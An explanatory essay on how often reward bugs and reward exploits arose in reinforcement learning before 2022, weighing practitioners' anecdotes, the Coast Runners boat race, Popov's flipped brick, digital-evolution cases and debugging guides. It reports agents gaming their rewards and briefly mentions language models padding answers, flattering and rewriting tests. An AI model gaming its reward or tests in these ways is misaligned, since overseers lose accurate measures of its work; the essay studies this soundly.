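# How often reward bugs arose in reinforcement learning work before 2022

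## What is a reward bug, and what would a rate of them count?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to build systems that play Go and video games, to control simulated and real robots, and more recently to improve language models. The engineer writes a rule for scoring behaviour instead of demonstrating the right behaviour, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. If the engineer makes a mistake in the rule or forgets to include a requirement, the system can score well while doing something nobody wanted.

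The best-known reward bug comes from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells how an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course learned to circle through the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Collections of such stories contain dozens of entries, but they can't give a rate because nobody recorded the training runs in which nothing of the kind happened. "Reward bug" is a loose name for a family of related problems, so a rate depends on which problem one counts and what one divides by.

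### The basic vocabulary

The learning program is the *agent*, and the world it acts in is the *environment*, which may be a game, a physics simulator or a real room. *Part 1* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial describes their interaction as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen or the angles of a robot's joints, and takes an action. The environment changes, and the *reward function* turns the result into a number. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its *policy*. In deep reinforcement learning, the kind that dominated research from the mid-2010s, the policy is usually a neural network or is derived from one.

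An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way,

R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

or else a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that lie further off. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. The aim of training is a policy whose return is as high as possible on average.

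An agent that trains from scratch begins by acting more or less at random. The algorithm makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable, then the agent tries again, and this cycle repeats. Simulated robots with simple bodies needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay by a researcher at Google Brain (Irpan, 2018). A *run* is one training of one agent with fixed code and settings. Each run has a *random seed*, the number from which the computer generates all its chance events, including the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves. Changing only the seed can change the outcome. When Irpan trained ten agents to balance a pendulum, a very easy task, using identical code and different seeds, only seven learned it.

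A *sparse* reward is given only for success. A *shaped* reward is also given for getting closer, or for behaviour that the designer expects to help, and agents often learn from it much faster. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write the shaped reward as the true reward plus a shaping reward. Adding a shaping reward can change which policy scores best. Krakovna and colleagues name one safe exception, "potential-based" shaping, in which an agent that leaves a better position loses the points it earned by reaching it. The green blocks in Coast Runners were not rewarded this way.

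### Five troubles on one task

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated wheeled robot to push a crate across a room and leave it on a square painted on the floor. Each episode lasts 500 steps.

The engineer decides to reward progress. If d_t is the distance from the crate to the centre of the square at step t, the reward should be d_t − d_{t+1}, which is positive whenever the crate gets closer. The engineer types the two terms in the wrong order, so the robot earns points by pushing the crate away and finishes with it against the far wall. This is a *reward-code fault*, in which the intended reward is sound but the code computes something else. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a real case. While reorganising their code, researchers introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both a language model's reward and a penalty for straying from natural text. The model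 therefore learned to write fluent text of the kind that human raters scored lowest. The raters had been told to give low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem when it was over.

Now suppose the code computes exactly what the engineer intended, which is one point each time the crate enters the square. A robot that delivers the crate and stops earns 1 point. A robot that knocks the crate out and pushes it back in every 20 steps earns 25. This reward is *misspecified*, because its best-scoring behaviour is not the behaviour the engineer wanted. The flaw exists before any training, and would exist even if no robot ever learned to exploit it. Knox and colleagues rely on this when they examine reward functions from self-driving research without training any cars.

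A *reward exploit* is an event, such as a trained robot actually shuttling the crate in and out and collecting its 25 points. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and Krakovna and colleagues define the latter as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Whether a misspecified reward leads to an exploit depends partly on the learner. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A faulty reward can therefore look harmless until somebody trains a better agent on it.

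A reward can also be correct but nearly useless for training. For example, the robot might earn one point if the crate is wholly inside the square at the end of the episode, and nothing otherwise. The best-scoring behaviour is then exactly the wanted one. But this reward is *too sparse*, because a robot that starts by moving at random may never deliver the crate, in which case every episode returns zero and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. *Bad scaling* can do similar damage. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking of behaviours, but in many algorithms it makes the corrections to the network larger, which can make training unstable.

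The last group is failures *unrelated to the reward*. Suppose the engineer has put the two terms of the progress reward in the right order. If the robot learns the task with one seed but spins in a corner for the whole run with another, that is a *seed failure*. The robot can also get stuck in a *local optimum*, a mediocre behaviour that the agent stops improving on although a better-scoring one exists. For example, when a pillar stands between the crate and the square, the robot might push the crate up to the pillar and leave it there, because going round would lose points before it gained any. If the engineer forgot the lines that make the robot try random actions, that is an *algorithm bug*. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, in which an agent learning to balance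 a pole on a cart got stuck at a low reward because its exploration code was missing. An observer could easily have mistaken this for a bad reward.

These problems can be hard to tell apart. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged runner that was rewarded for forward speed and learned to flip over and move along on its back. Irpan counts this as a local optimum, though it looks like an exploit. A workable test is whether the wanted behaviour would have scored higher. If it would, the reward ranked the two behaviours correctly and the search failed to find the better one. If the odd behaviour scores higher, the reward was wrong. The test helps less when the reward is sparse, because one person will blame the reward for providing no guidance and another will blame the algorithm for exploring badly.

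Published categories do not always follow these distinctions either. *muPRL* (2024), a study of real faults in reinforcement learning programs, uses the heading "Reward Function" for both poorly designed rewards and needless normalisation, a rescaling of the rewards that harms training. A tally under that heading therefore counts misspecified rewards and scaling problems together.

The choice of definition can settle the answer in advance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare the proxy reward that the agent trains on with the true reward that the designer cares about. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, if all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of rewards can meet this standard only when one of them is constant (leaving aside the trivial case in which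 both rank all policies alike). By this standard, practically every hand-written reward is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly describes proxy rewards for complex tasks as "nearly always misspecified", but it reserves the term reward hacking for what a learned policy does. Under that definition, reward hacking could be rare even if nearly all rewards are flawed.

### Forty runs and several answers

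In the crate example, the engineer might need four drafts of the reward before the robot behaves as intended. Writing a reward, training the robot, looking at the result and editing the reward is *trial-and-error reward design*. Each draft gets ten runs, each with a different seed.

The entry draft gives a point each time the crate enters the square, and all ten robots learn to shuttle it in and out. The engineer then writes an overlap draft, which gives a point for every step on which the crate overlaps the square at all, minus a small penalty for motor power. Six robots push the crate just over the line and switch off, because pushing further would use power without earning more points. The other four never learn to move the crate. To avoid loopholes, the engineer next rewards only a complete delivery, and no robot ever earns a point. In the last draft, the progress draft, the undiscounted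 rewards add up to d₀ − d_T, the starting distance minus the final distance, so shuttling the crate back and forth gains nothing. Seven robots do the task, and three fail because of an unlucky seed.

| Draft reward | Runs with an exploit | Runs that failed to learn | Runs that trained as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Delivery only | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Progress | 0 | 3 | 7 |
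| Total | 16 | 17 | 7 |

The exploit rate depends on what is counted. Exploits occurred in 16 of 40 runs (40%) and in two of four drafts (50%). Counted by project, the rate is 100%, because the only project ran into an exploit. Counted by published reward, it is 0%, because the engineer's paper contains only the progress draft, which no robot exploited. A survey could also ask engineers whether they have ever seen an exploit. This engineer will always answer yes, even if every later project is free of exploits.

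All of these figures are correct, and they describe the same few weeks of work. People who read papers see the 0%, while people who talk to engineers hear something close to the 100%. The run-level figure depends on the engineer's habits, even though it looks the most exact. If the engineer had dropped the entry draft right after watching two robots shuttle the crate, the count would have been 8 exploits in 32 runs, or 25%, but two of the four drafts would still have been flawed.

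A low exploit rate does not mean that training succeeded. Of the 40 runs, 24 (60%) contained no exploit, but only 7 of those (17.5% of all runs) trained as intended. The other 17 (42.5%) failed to learn. It is also unclear how many of the failures were due to the reward. Exploits account for 16 of the 33 runs that did not do the task, or 48%. Adding the ten runs in which the reward was correct but too sparse raises the share to 79%. The four overlap runs that never moved the crate are even harder to classify, because the penalty for motor power may have taught those robots to stand still.

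### Cases without a denominator

A *curated list*, a collection of striking exploits that editors choose or contributors send in, cannot supply any of these percentages. Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviours "common" and report around 60 examples, gathered from older lists and other researchers. Those examples give an incomplete numerator, and the denominator, the total number of runs, drafts or projects they came from, could be several hundred or several million. The entries also count different things, since one may be a single odd run and another a flaw that spoiled a whole project. Some involve a fault in the simulator, as when a robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The crate project might contribute an entry or two to such a list, but its seven good runs and seventeen dull failures would not be recorded there.

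It is sensible to end the count in 2021 because the field changed soon afterwards. Until then, most researchers trained agents from scratch to play games or control robots, using rewards that a person had written as code. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) names Atari video games and robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo as the common benchmarks. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for language models by taking a network that already wrote fluently and training it on a reward that a second network had learned from human judgements. Rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests, became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. The meaning of "reward hacking" also widened. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues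 (2026) apply the term to padded answers, flattery, invented reasoning and the rewriting of tests. A learned reward has no hand-written formula in which a reader could spot a swapped term, and a model that can already write programs does not begin by acting at random, so a rate that combined its runs with those of agents trained from scratch would have no clear meaning.

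## What did practitioners say about how often rewards were exploited?

Between 2016 and 2021, several researchers who trained agents themselves wrote about how often rewards went wrong. They used words such as "common", "sometimes" and "the exception", and never gave a percentage. Most of them raised the subject while arguing about something else. Irpan's 2018 essay discusses it most fully, but makes two statements about frequency that seem to contradict each other.

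### Irpan's two statements

Irpan was working on robotics when he wrote the essay, and he wanted newcomers to know how often deep reinforcement learning fails. His first statement follows a series of stories about agents that behaved oddly because somebody had defined their reward badly. He was sick of hearing about "paperclip optimizers", imaginary superintelligent machines that wreck the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, and saw no reason to speculate that far "when present-day examples happen all the time".

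A few lines later he notes that people sometimes call such cases reward hacking, and writes that "Reward hacking is the exception." In his view, a much more common failure is a poor local optimum, caused by a bad balance between trying new actions and repeating those that already earn some reward.

Irpan said he cited mostly papers from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI because he saw that work most often, and that he usually took a paper's negative examples and left out its positive ones. That selection suits a warning to newcomers, but it means his examples can't be used to count successes.

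The essay also opens with Irpan's guess about how often reinforcement learning is the wrong tool. Whenever people ask him whether it can solve their problem, he tells them it can't, and he thinks he is right "at least 70% of the time". His reasons include the enormous amount of practice that agents need and the availability of older methods that work better, so the figure does not measure how many runs end in an exploit.

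### The cases behind the statements

One of his examples comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. At one stage the arm earned reward for the height of the brick, which the code measured at the brick's bottom face. The arm tipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face without lifting the brick. Popov and colleagues blamed "the wrong reference point on the brick". They mention two more surprises they met while designing the rewards. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping taught the arm a grip that was no use for stacking. In the other, the arm would not stack the brick because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

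All three failures occurred while the team was drafting the reward. The final version gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for a finished stack, with smoothly rising amounts in between. The arm learned the whole task with this reward, and the trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

In the same paper, Popov and colleagues compared four versions of the reward, with ten agents for each condition, and the results bear on Irpan's ranking. When every episode began with both bricks on the table, agents rewarded only for the finished stack learned nothing useful. Agents that also received a bonus for grasping learned to grasp, but very slowly. A further bonus for reaching sped this up, though the agents never got beyond grasping. Only the fullest version produced stacking. Popov and colleagues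 describe the other three results as failures to learn, not as exploits.

Even the flipped brick is hard to classify. In the final reward function, a stacked brick earned four times as much per step as a held one. If earlier drafts of the function used similar values, the arm that tipped the brick over was exploiting the reward but was also stuck in a local optimum, since stacking would have scored higher. The drafts may have used quite different values, in which case the flip was only an exploit.

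Irpan's second published case is *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), in which researchers at the software company Salesforce trained a network to shorten news articles. Their reward was a version of ROUGE, an automatic score for how closely the wording of a summary matches one written by a person. The network first learned by imitating human summaries. Further training on the reward alone raised its score from 35.49 to 39.08, but readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 on a ten-point scale. Human raters judged readability by comparing summaries of 100 articles without knowing which system had written them. The summaries tended to end in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races."

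The Salesforce team also fixed this, by training the network on ROUGE and imitation at the same time. Readability rose to 7.04, the best of the three systems, and the ROUGE score was 36.90, still above where it had started. The team had also tried another version of ROUGE as the reward. The network exploited that reward too, producing summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

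Irpan heard the remaining three stories from other researchers:

- A coworker was teaching an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds, and the coworker had attached no penalty to this. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave quickly and finish with zero.
- A friend was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, and nothing held the table in place. The arm learned to slam the table so hard that it fell over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm.
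- A researcher described in a talk how a simulated hand was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The reward measured how far the nail went in, and the hand punched the nail in without the hammer. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, whereupon the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

Only the hammer story includes an attempted repair, and the repair led to a second exploit. Irpan does not say how any of the three projects ended. He describes the first two in the present tense, as ongoing work, so they were probably drafts too. He says that the accounts are second-hand and that he has seen no video of the behaviour, but he found none of it implausible because he had "been burned by RL too many times".

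Irpan was annoyed when OpenAI published the boat race story, because he thought its point was "blindingly obvious". But when he began to write his own essay, he realised that the boat race was the most compelling video of a misspecified reward. That could be because researchers met bad rewards so routinely that few of them bothered to film one, or because spectacular cases were scarce.

### Can both statements be true?

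Every reward exploit in Irpan's essay comes from someone else's work, but the two local optima he shows seem to come from his own experiments. One is the runner that moved along on its back, and the other is a simulated arm that spun at top speed and never reached for its target. A researcher hears about exploits from the whole field but sees failures mostly in his own runs, so exploits can be rare in those runs and still come up often in conversation.

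The same number of exploits can fairly be described as happening all the time or as the exception, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 500 researchers each train 200 agents a year, for a total of 100,000 runs. Suppose also that 30% of the runs fail for reasons such as local optima and unlucky seeds (3 of Irpan's 10 pendulum runs failed), and that another 2% end in an exploit. The field would then produce 2,000 exploits a year, or more than five a day, but they would make up only one in 16 failures.

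Other numbers fit both statements just as well. If exploits occurred in 0.2% of runs, there would still be about four a week, and if they occurred in 10%, other failures would still outnumber them three to one. The two statements are compatible, but they leave the exploit rate uncertain by a factor of 50 or more. "The exception" also compares exploits with other failures, so it doesn't indicate how many runs succeeded.

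The definitions also differ between the two statements. To Irpan, "reward hacking" implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the intended one. The agent that walked out of the room may not qualify, because reaching its goal could well have earned more than zero. So some of the things that happen all the time, according to the first statement, would not count as reward hacking in the second.

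Another difficulty is that researchers differed in how often they wrote rewards. Irpan remarks that Atari games are a convenient benchmark partly because the goal is to maximise the score, so "you never have to worry about defining your reward". People who test new algorithms on ready-made tasks have few chances to get a reward wrong, and their failures will mostly be failures of search. People who invent their own tasks, as Popov and colleagues did, write a new reward each time. Irpan's ranking could be right for researchers who use ready-made tasks without being right for those who invent their own.

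### Ninety anecdotes from digital evolution

A larger body of first-hand testimony comes from digital evolution, a neighbouring field in which a computer keeps a population of candidate programs or designs and copies the better ones with random changes over many generations. A *fitness function* scores the candidates, much as a reward function does in reinforcement learning, and it goes wrong in similar ways. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for stories of surprising results on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers.

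Lehman and colleagues describe their anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. They offered co-authorship to everyone whose story they selected, which gave people with a good story a reason to write in. People whose experiments had gone smoothly had nothing to send. The 32 anecdotes are also not all about exploits. They fall into four groups, two of which cover misspecified fitness functions and bugs in software or hardware. The other two cover welcome surprises, in which evolution did better than expected or hit on something found in living creatures.

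They claim that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This ranks one kind of surprise against the others, much as Irpan ranked kinds of failure. They also claim that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception", which they infer from the diversity and abundance of their examples. But the examples go back to the early 1990s, and there is no count of the experiments the examples came from.

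Some of the anecdotes give a rough idea of how often a flaw in the set-up spoiled the results within a single experiment, from a few outcomes to nearly all of them. Peter Krčah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. With this first set-up, he mostly describes real jumping, by creatures about 15 cm tall that rose about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally the result was a tall, motionless tower, which had a high centre of gravity without jumping. In a video game called NERO, robots "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls because of a bug in the game engine.

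Repairs were common here too. As with the thrown hammer, closing one loophole exposed another when Krčah changed the score to the height of the block that had started lowest. Evolution then produced top-heavy creatures on a long pole, which kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled. Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a program that evolves fixes for faulty software. When used to repair a sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list, because the tests did not count an empty list as out of order. GenProg's users eventually stopped such exploits by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, evolution first placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, got a result that broke another physical law, and gave up the collaboration.

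Lehman and colleagues add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about fitness functions, but even they sometimes get comical results when they first explore a new simulation. If the same is true of reward functions, a rate of exploitation measured among beginners would be too high for experts, and the first reward functions written for a new task would be exploited most often.

### Other practitioners, and Tessler's reply

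Jack Clark and Dario Amodei gave a milder estimate in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where they published the boat race. They wrote that researchers often settle for a proxy that is easy to measure. "Often this works well," they added, "but sometimes" it leads to undesired or even dangerous actions. Few other statements from the period mention cases in which an imperfect reward worked. The boat race is their evidence that proxies sometimes fail, but they offer no evidence that proxies often work well.

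Amodei also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that describes a "proliferation" of reward hacking across many domains. But it says that in the relatively simple systems of the day the problems "may not occur", or that developers can correct them during ordinary testing and revision. It also says that exploits inside a larger system can often go undetected, so practitioners' reports may undercount them.

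Researchers who wrote about where their time went tended to name problems other than reward exploitation. Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes the eight months of spare time he spent reproducing a paper in which an agent learns from human judgements. He lost a couple of months to a fault in how his code normalised rewards and image data. The fault was partly in the reward code, but it stopped the agent from learning and gave it nothing to exploit. He also warns of another learning problem. When people design a simple test environment, it is "easy to mess up" whether the rewards convey enough information to solve the task.

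Andrew Ng, whose teams had applied reinforcement learning to cars, helicopters, four-legged robots and robot snakes, emphasized tuning. In the undated column *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning*, he says that badly chosen settings feel as though they could make training 100 times slower, "if it converges at all". Andrej Karpathy, in a forum comment that Irpan quotes, also blamed poor tuning and chance. Both accounts match Irpan's view that most of the trouble lay in getting agents to learn anything. Exploits could still have been common, because someone might spend two months on one bug but fix ten faulty rewards in an afternoon each.

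In 2020, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel gave the most direct answer to Irpan. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, he argued that researchers had since tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. He would say the method worked if it had overcome the instability of a few years earlier, when some seeds might succeed while many failed utterly. He thought that by 2020 agents could consistently find good solutions to complex problems. He said much less about rewards. He pointed to methods that learn from people's preferences where a reward function is lacking, but gave no view on how often agents exploit hand-written rewards.

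Tessler was thus disputing only Irpan's claim about the more common failure. If he was right, the ranking would have begun to change. The invented field of 100,000 runs had 2,000 exploits and 30,000 other failures. If better algorithms cut the other failures to 5,000 and exploits stayed at 2,000, exploits would rise from one in 16 failures to two in seven, even though no one had become worse at writing rewards. Irpan's 2018 ranking therefore can't simply be applied to 2021.

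Tessler also described a mismatch between goal and training that affected practically every project in his area, the control of simulated robots. Researchers judged an agent by its total reward within a fixed number of steps, but their algorithms maximised a discounted sum, which can favour a different policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead. In Tessler's tests, this setting was best for a hopping robot, but a swimming robot needed a longer planning horizon. He thought training this way worked relatively well on the problems of the day. Counting the mismatch as a misspecified reward would therefore put the rate close to 100% in a field where agents mostly did what their designers wanted.

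### How the stories travelled

By the end of the period, researchers often said that exploits were frequent. Krakovna and colleagues called them "common" in 2020. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2021) that reward hacking had been "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied".

Practitioners often had the same cases in mind, so their agreement counts for less than if each had drawn on separate experience. Popov and colleagues mentioned the flipped brick in part of one sentence, in a paper about a method that worked. Irpan retold it at greater length and noted in passing that the team had succeeded. Krakovna and colleagues then used it as their opening example, with an animation, and left out the success. Irpan retold OpenAI's boat race in much the same way, as did Krakovna and colleagues.

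A striking case is also more likely to be remembered. Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that his thread about a simulated cheetah went viral on Twitter, and that the cheetah then entered DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples. He calls the agent's solution "quite a flashy" one. The list would not have included a cheetah that just fell over or one that ran properly.

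Later writers generalized from the collected stories. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) states that "Many RL agents trained on hard-coded reward functions learn to reward hack", citing the DeepMind collection and one other paper. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue". Both claims may well be true, but a curated list can't establish either because it doesn't show how many agents were trained in total.

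Published papers do little to correct this, because they leave out most of the work. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers conventionally report their final successful experiments as if they had run no others, and that reviewers often punish those who report more. Researchers therefore passed on their failures by word of mouth, in what Lehman and colleagues call an oral tradition. These stories are decent evidence that rewards were exploited and that practitioners were not surprised by it, but poor evidence of how often it happened.

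Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers in their field about how often they encounter surprises, but noted that the results would still depend on what people chose to report. A log kept during the work would be better, and Rahtz nearly had one. He recorded his current runs, the question each was meant to answer and the results, sorted by type of run. He published totals for the hours he spent on each stage, the computer time and the bill of about $850, but no tally of how the runs ended.

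## When a training run failed, how often was the reward to blame?

The most direct evidence would be a log like Rahtz's with a tally of how each run ended and why. Without one, the evidence is indirect and comes from debugging guides, in which experienced researchers told newcomers what to check first, and from studies in which software engineers collected faults reported online and sorted them by cause. Both start from training that went wrong, so they show how people divided the blame among causes, but not how many runs failed.

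The guides mostly attribute failures to programming errors, and their comments on the reward are usually about its size or the way the code handles it. Of the two fault studies, one has no category for badly defined rewards, but the other puts almost a third of its faults under the reward function.

### What the debugging guides blame

Faulty reinforcement learning code tends to keep running, whereas most faulty programs crash or give a visibly wrong answer. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, Achiam (2018) warned newcomers that broken code "almost always fails silently", meaning that it appears to run fine but the agent never learns the task. Usually, he wrote, the code uses the wrong equation or sends data to the wrong place. He advised readers to search hard for bugs before changing the settings. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) likewise describe faults that cause unexpected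 behaviour without an explicit failure.

Very different mistakes can produce the same flat curve of low returns, so a guide that ranks causes is based only on what its author found in the cases that someone diagnosed.

Andy Jones gave similar advice in *Debugging RL, Without the Agonizing Pain* (2021). In his experience, people whose implementation doesn't work like to adjust the network or the settings, but most often they have a bug. He says the most common problem among beginners who write their own implementations is that the numbers that reach the network are too large or too small, and this problem does concern the reward.

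The scale matters because many algorithms train a *value network*, which predicts the return the agent can expect from its current position. Suppose an agent earns 1 point at each of 500 steps, and γ is 0.99. The correct prediction at the start is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or about 99. A new network outputs numbers near zero, so its first error is about 99. If each step earned 0.01 points instead, the error would be about 1. Under the usual squared-error rule, corrections to the network are proportional to the error, so the first agent's network receives corrections about 100 times as large and may never settle. Jones recommends multiplying the rewards by a fixed, hand-chosen number so that the network's targets fall roughly between −1 and 1. Two years later, *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) still observed that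 most methods rely heavily on well-normalised rewards.

Jones also lists the usual suspects, the few places where most bugs turn up. One is discounting around episode resets. A program typically works out returns backwards from the last step, using

G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1},

where G_t is the return from step t onwards. Many programs store one episode directly after another, so at the final step of an episode the code has to drop the second term. If it doesn't, a robot that drives off a table gets credit for whatever it earns in the next episode, after the simulator has put it back. Another suspect is the code that stores and groups the agent's experience, which can pair rewards with the wrong observations. If every reward arrives one step late, a robot that bumps the crate towards the square and then turns away will learn that turning away earned the points. Both are reward-code faults.

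Correcting badly scaled rewards can also cause problems. According to *DeepRLHacks*, an attendee's published notes on a talk John Schulman of OpenAI gave in August 2017, one should scale rewards but never shift them, because shifting affects the agent's "will to live". Scaling preserves the ranking of behaviours, but adding a constant c to every reward turns a return R into R + cT, where T is the number of steps in the episode, which gives the agent a reason to make episodes longer or shorter.

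A programmer who only wants tidier numbers can turn a correct reward into a misspecified one. For example, a robot might lose 1 point per step until it leaves a maze, with a limit of 200 steps. Leaving after 20 steps gives a total reward of −20, and wandering until time runs out gives −200. If the programmer adds 2 to every reward, those totals become 20 and 200, so the robot does best by never leaving. Subtracting the average reward, a routine step in normalising other kinds of data, would make every step worth 0 and give the robot no reason to do anything.

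### Jones's probe environments

Jones trains the agent on a series of tiny artificial tasks, which he calls probe environments, to find out which part of the code is broken. Each task adds one complication, so the first one the agent fails points to the fault.

1. The agent has only one possible action, always observes 0, and receives a reward of 1 after a single step. The value network only has to learn to predict 1. If it can't, the fault lies in the calculation of its error or in the optimiser, the routine that corrects the network.
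2. There is still one action and one step, but the observation is randomly +1 or −1 and the reward depends on it. A network that learned the constant reward but can't learn this one is failing to connect its input to its output. Jones blames backpropagation, the procedure that passes corrections back through the network's layers.
3. The episode now lasts two steps. The agent observes 0 and then 1, and the reward of 1 comes only at the end. With γ = 0.99, the network should predict 0.99 at the first step and 1 at the second. If the agent passed the second probe and fails here, the discounting is broken.
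4. The agent has two actions for the first time. The observation is always 0, the episode lasts one step, and one action earns +1 while the other earns −1. An agent that doesn't learn to pick the better action has a fault in one of three places: the estimate of how much better an action did than expected, the formula that scores the policy, or the step that updates it. Jones suggests working out the right values for all three by hand and comparing them with the program's.
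5. There are two actions and two possible observations, and the reward depends on both. The agent should learn the right action for each observation, and the value network should learn that both observations are worth 1. If the value network fails only now, the program is probably feeding it stale experience, collected before the policy improved.

Only the third probe tests how the code handles rewards. None of the five can reveal a misspecified reward, because Jones wrote the rewards himself and made the right answer obvious. If an engineer rewards a robot each time the crate enters the square, the code could pass all five probes and the robot could still learn to move the crate in and out repeatedly.

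Other programmers adopted the method. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, from the reinforcement learning library AgileRL, recommends Jones's guide and supplies ready-made probes for several kinds of agent. AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* extends the idea to language models. In the simplest task, the model has to produce a fixed target, and in the next, the target depends on the digit in the prompt.

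### Six buggy programs in ten

The closest figure to a bug rate from the period comes from OpenAI (2017), a post released with the company's own implementations of well-known algorithms. OpenAI looked at ten popular reimplementations by other programmers and noticed that six had subtle bugs, which a community member had found and the program's author had confirmed.

The ten programs were not a random sample. If they had been, the 95% interval for the true share of such programs with a confirmed bug would run from about 31% to 83%. The sample could overstate that share, because popular programs have more users who might find a bug, or understate it, because some of the other four programs may have had bugs that nobody had found yet. The count also covers programs rather than training runs, and a program could contain one of these bugs and still train an agent, since OpenAI described them as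 "non-breaking bugs".

None of the bugs OpenAI described was a wrong reward function. One program ignored part of its training signal on some examples. Another reported scores higher than the true result, which could make a poor agent look good without changing what it learned. OpenAI's own program played the game Seaquest badly because converting the picture to greyscale had erased the fish. In the original paper, the sentence about limiting the size of errors was ambiguous, and programmers who read it the more natural way wrote code that learned nothing from the agent's largest errors.

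Researchers who wrote about their own problems named similar causes. Irpan planned to spend two or three weeks implementing an algorithm at Google Brain, but it took six because of several software bugs, even though he could ask the first author of the algorithm's paper questions. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* (Winter, 2021) describes a severe drop in performance that took Clemens Winter over a month to track down. He had accidentally included a single input feature without normalising it. In another of his projects, a game unit gathered resources well but began to move at random once it had built new units, because the program was shuffling the units' positions at every step.

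*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a failure that did involve the reward. Rahtz's agent learned from a second network that predicted rewards from video clips, and this network's accuracy looked fine during the months when training failed. He found the fault almost by accident, when he looked closely at the predicted rewards. He had normalised the images for the agent but forgotten to normalise them for the reward predictor, and had also made a mistake in normalising the rewards. His other two bugs did not involve the design of a reward. One was in how the program ran several tasks at once, and he missed it for months because its only symptom was a slow fall in speed. The other was a mistake in how the reward predictor randomly switched off parts of its network during training, and training stopped working altogether when he corrected it.

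The guides differ in which reward problems they mention:

| Guide | Reward-code faults | Misspecified rewards | Reward exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *DeepRLHacks*, 2017 | Bad scaling | Shifted rewards | Not mentioned |
| Rahtz, 2018 | Bad normalisation | Rewards that don't convey enough to solve the task | Not mentioned |
| Achiam, 2018 | Only as wrong equations in general | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
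| Jones, 2021 | Scale, discounting, mispaired rewards | Not among the usual suspects | Not among the usual suspects |
| PyTorch, undated | Bad scaling | Hints worth more than the goal | Yes |

The last row refers to PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist for users of a widely used software library. It warns that when a reward has several parts, one may be easier to earn than the rest, and the agent may settle for that one. It suggests multiplying the parts instead of adding them. If a robot earns up to 1 point for speed and up to 1 for smooth movement, standing still earns 1 if the parts are added but 0 if they are multiplied. The checklist also discusses a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for kicking the ball. This reward speeds up learning, but exploiting it may be worth more than scoring, so the checklist suggests gradually reducing it to zero during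 training.

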